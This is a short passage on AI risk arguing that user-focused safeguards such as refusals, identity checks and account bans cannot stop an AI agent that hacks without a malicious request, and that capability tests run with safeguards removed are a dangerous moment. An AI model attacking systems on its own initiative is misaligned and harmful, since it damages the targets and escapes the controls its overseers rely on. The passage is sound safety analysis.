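Labs had treated hacking mainly as something a criminal might do with their models, so many of their safeguards were meant to control users. Refusals, identity checks and account bans help against criminals but can't stop an agent that attacks without a malicious request. Hacking ability is dangerous in either case, and a lab that measures it only to decide which customers may use the model will overlook part of the risk. Dangerous-capability evaluations need particular care, because testers often remove safeguards to find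 out what a model can do. Removing them is sensible if the only adversary is a future user, but if the model might attack by itself, the test is one of the most dangerous times to run it.
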